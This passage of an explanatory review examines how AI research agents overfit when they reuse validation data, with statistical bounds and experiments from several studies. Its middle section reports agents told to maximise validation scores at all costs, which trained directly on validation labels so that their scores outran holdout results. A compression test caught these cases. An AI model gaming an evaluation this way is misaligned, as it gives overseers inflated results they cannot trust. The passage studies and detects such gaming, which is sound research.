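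A 5% margin is generous. It allows a reproducer to score 89.3% where the explorer scored 94%, so overfitting by a point or two would go unnoticed. The formal guarantee for a 32-token prompt is also weak, because it treats every possible string of tokens as equally likely. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and 5,000 validation examples, it allows an error of about 20 percentage points. The explorer's results on a separate holdout set are stronger evidence against overfitting, since they stayed close to its validation results on all eight datasets.

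In a second experiment, Bertran and colleagues restricted what the explorer could see. After each submission it learned only whether the model had beaten the best so far, a one-bit version of the Ladder. The first model always counts as an improvement. If the explorer makes at most T submissions, there are therefore

N_j = C(T − 1, j − 1)

possible histories up to its j-th improvement. As with SparseValidate, counting these histories limits the error at that improvement to

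ε_j = √( ln(2N_j/δ_j) / (2n) )

where the failure probabilities δ_j add up to at most 5%. The experiment allowed 50 submissions and seven improvements, with δ_j = 0.05/7. For n = 5,000, the margin is 2.4 percentage points at the first improvement, where there is only one possible history, and 4.7 at the seventh, where there are about 14 million. On the five classification tasks, a sharper inequality for accuracies brought the margins down to between 0.6 and 2.5 points. The actual differences between validation and holdout accuracy were at most 1.9 points.

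On all eight datasets, explorers with one-bit feedback did as well as those that saw full scores, or slightly better. The full scores contained much more information about the validation set, but the explorers did not need it because they mostly chose between strategies whose effects were large enough to show up in a yes-or-no answer.

Next, Bertran and colleagues tried to make the agents overfit. They gave them the validation examples and labels, told them to maximise the validation score at all costs, and for several tasks made the validation set smaller or added wrong labels. CIFAR-10, for example, had only 200 validation images. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the holdout result in relative terms. When a reproducer worked from a 128-token prompt, the compression test rejected all 38 of these checkpoints and six of the other 64.

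The agents had usually trained directly on the validation data, so the experiment shows that compression exposes memorised data. It does not test whether compression would detect overfitting that builds up gradually through validation scores.

Using a language model as the expert also creates a problem. Arora and Zhang's expert must know nothing learned from the test set, but Claude's training data include years of research on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. For the classification datasets with standard test data, Bertran and colleagues split those data into validation and holdout halves. Both halves may have influenced the published methods in Claude's training data, so comparing them could not reveal overfitting from that earlier research. The synthetic gene-expression data have no such history and gave the same result, which is reassuring. Bertran and colleagues say that datasets collected after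 the model's training would provide a more direct test.

### Do long agent searches overfit?

Other work had suggested that AI research agents overfit when they search for long enough. *AIRA2* (Hambardzumyan, Baldwin and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 study by Edan Toledo and others, whose agents worked on old Kaggle competitions. Performance declined during long searches, and choosing each agent's final submission by test score instead of validation score increased the share of runs that won a medal by 9 to 13 percentage points. This increase overstates the harm from reusing validation data, because choosing by test score also benefits from luck on the test set.

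Hambardzumyan and colleagues reproduced the decline and then looked for its cause. In the older setup, each agent wrote its own evaluation code and could split the data differently every time. In the new one, a separate program scored every candidate on the same hidden search set, which contained 10% of the labelled data. Another 10% was used only to choose the final submission. The table gives the mean percentile rank (100 is best) against human competitors on 30 competitions.

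| Evaluation | 3 hours | 24 hours | 72 hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agents' own | 43.4 | 56.8 | 56.3 |
| Fixed and hidden | 59.9 | 71.8 | 76.0 |

Fixing the search set means the same examples are reused more, so it should have made the decline worse if reuse were the cause. Instead, performance kept improving for three days. Choosing the final submission on the heavily used search set also worked almost as well as choosing it on the untouched data. Hambardzumyan and colleagues therefore blame the decline on inconsistent evaluation. A poor candidate could win because of a lucky split, and in one case a bug produced perfect validation scores. They warn that true overfitting could still become a problem when agents have more computing power.

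An experiment with game-playing programs suggests the opposite. In *Compiled Agency*, Huang and Xiao (2026) asked coding agents to write a program that plays a roguelike, a game in which a number called a seed determines each level's layout. The agents could test their program on any seeds, and a hidden exam then scored it on 80 others. Because the game is deterministic, a program can overfit to particular seeds. In 65 of the 91 roguelike sessions that the agent ended itself, its final check included only seeds it had already used.

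Huang and Xiao paused sessions partway and continued each one in two copies, one with the validation seeds the agent had been using and one with new seeds. The agents did not know which they had. With Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the copy with new seeds produced the better program in all nine completed pairs, by an average of 12.4 percentage points on the exam (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 20.1).

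Nine wins out of nine would be unlikely by chance, but Huang and Xiao had started twelve pairs and three were unfinished. If those three had been losses, a split at least as uneven as 9 to 3 would occur by chance about 15% of the time. Twelve pairs with Claude Opus 5 showed no clear effect, perhaps because most of its programs already passed the whole exam when the session paused. Eight pairs with Claude Sonnet 5 also showed no clear effect, and some of those agents never used the validation seeds. Huang and Xiao claim only that new seeds help when the program can still improve and the agent uses them.

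Even for Fable 5, the cause of the improvement is uncertain. An agent that receives new seeds has also seen more seeds in total, so it may discover weaknesses that the old ones did not expose, even if it had not overfitted to them. The experiment shows that refreshing the validation data can improve a program, but not whether the improvement comes from less reuse or from more data.

### When reuse is harmless and when it is not

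Much depends on how the real differences between candidates compare with the noise in their scores. Suppose that the candidates' true accuracies vary with standard deviation τ and that each score has a sampling error with standard deviation s. If both are normally distributed, luck accounts on average for a share

s² / (τ² + s²)

of a candidate's lead over the average. For classifiers around 94% accuracy, s is 0.24 percentage points with 10,000 test images and 1.7 points with 200. If true accuracies vary by one point, luck accounts for about 5% of the lead with the larger test set and 74% with the smaller one. With coin-flip labels τ is zero, so the entire lead is luck. This formula covers only the choice among candidates fixed in advance, but it helps explain why large benchmarks with real progress hold up well. It also fits the trouble in the Kaggle competition with 90 public examples.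 For the one with seven people, the number of people is a better guide to the sample size than the number of recordings.

Sample size also matters in an adaptive search. In Sun and colleagues' self-improvement experiment, the overstatement from always promoting the best-scoring candidate fell from 0.43 points with 2,000 examples to 0.15 with 10,000.

How the analyst combines the results matters even more. That search scored up to 1,600 candidates. A majority vote of 1,600 random classifiers on 2,000 examples would gain 26 points by chance alone. The search kept one candidate at a time and needed real improvements to continue, whereas the vote combines the chance gains of every candidate. Studies that combine many weak predictors measured on few patients are more like the vote, and even careful researchers can overfit badly in them.

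Access to individual examples also suggests a higher risk of overfitting. The agents that Bertran and colleagues studied did not noticeably overfit when they saw only scores, but often did when they could open the validation files. A team that inspects its test-set errors one by one learns far more than it would from the average score, and studies of leaderboards do not cover that case.

How much inflation is acceptable depends on the claim. Half a point of inflation hardly matters when a new method is five points better than the old one. On MRPC, where the two best models differ by 0.27 points, it could determine which one appears better.
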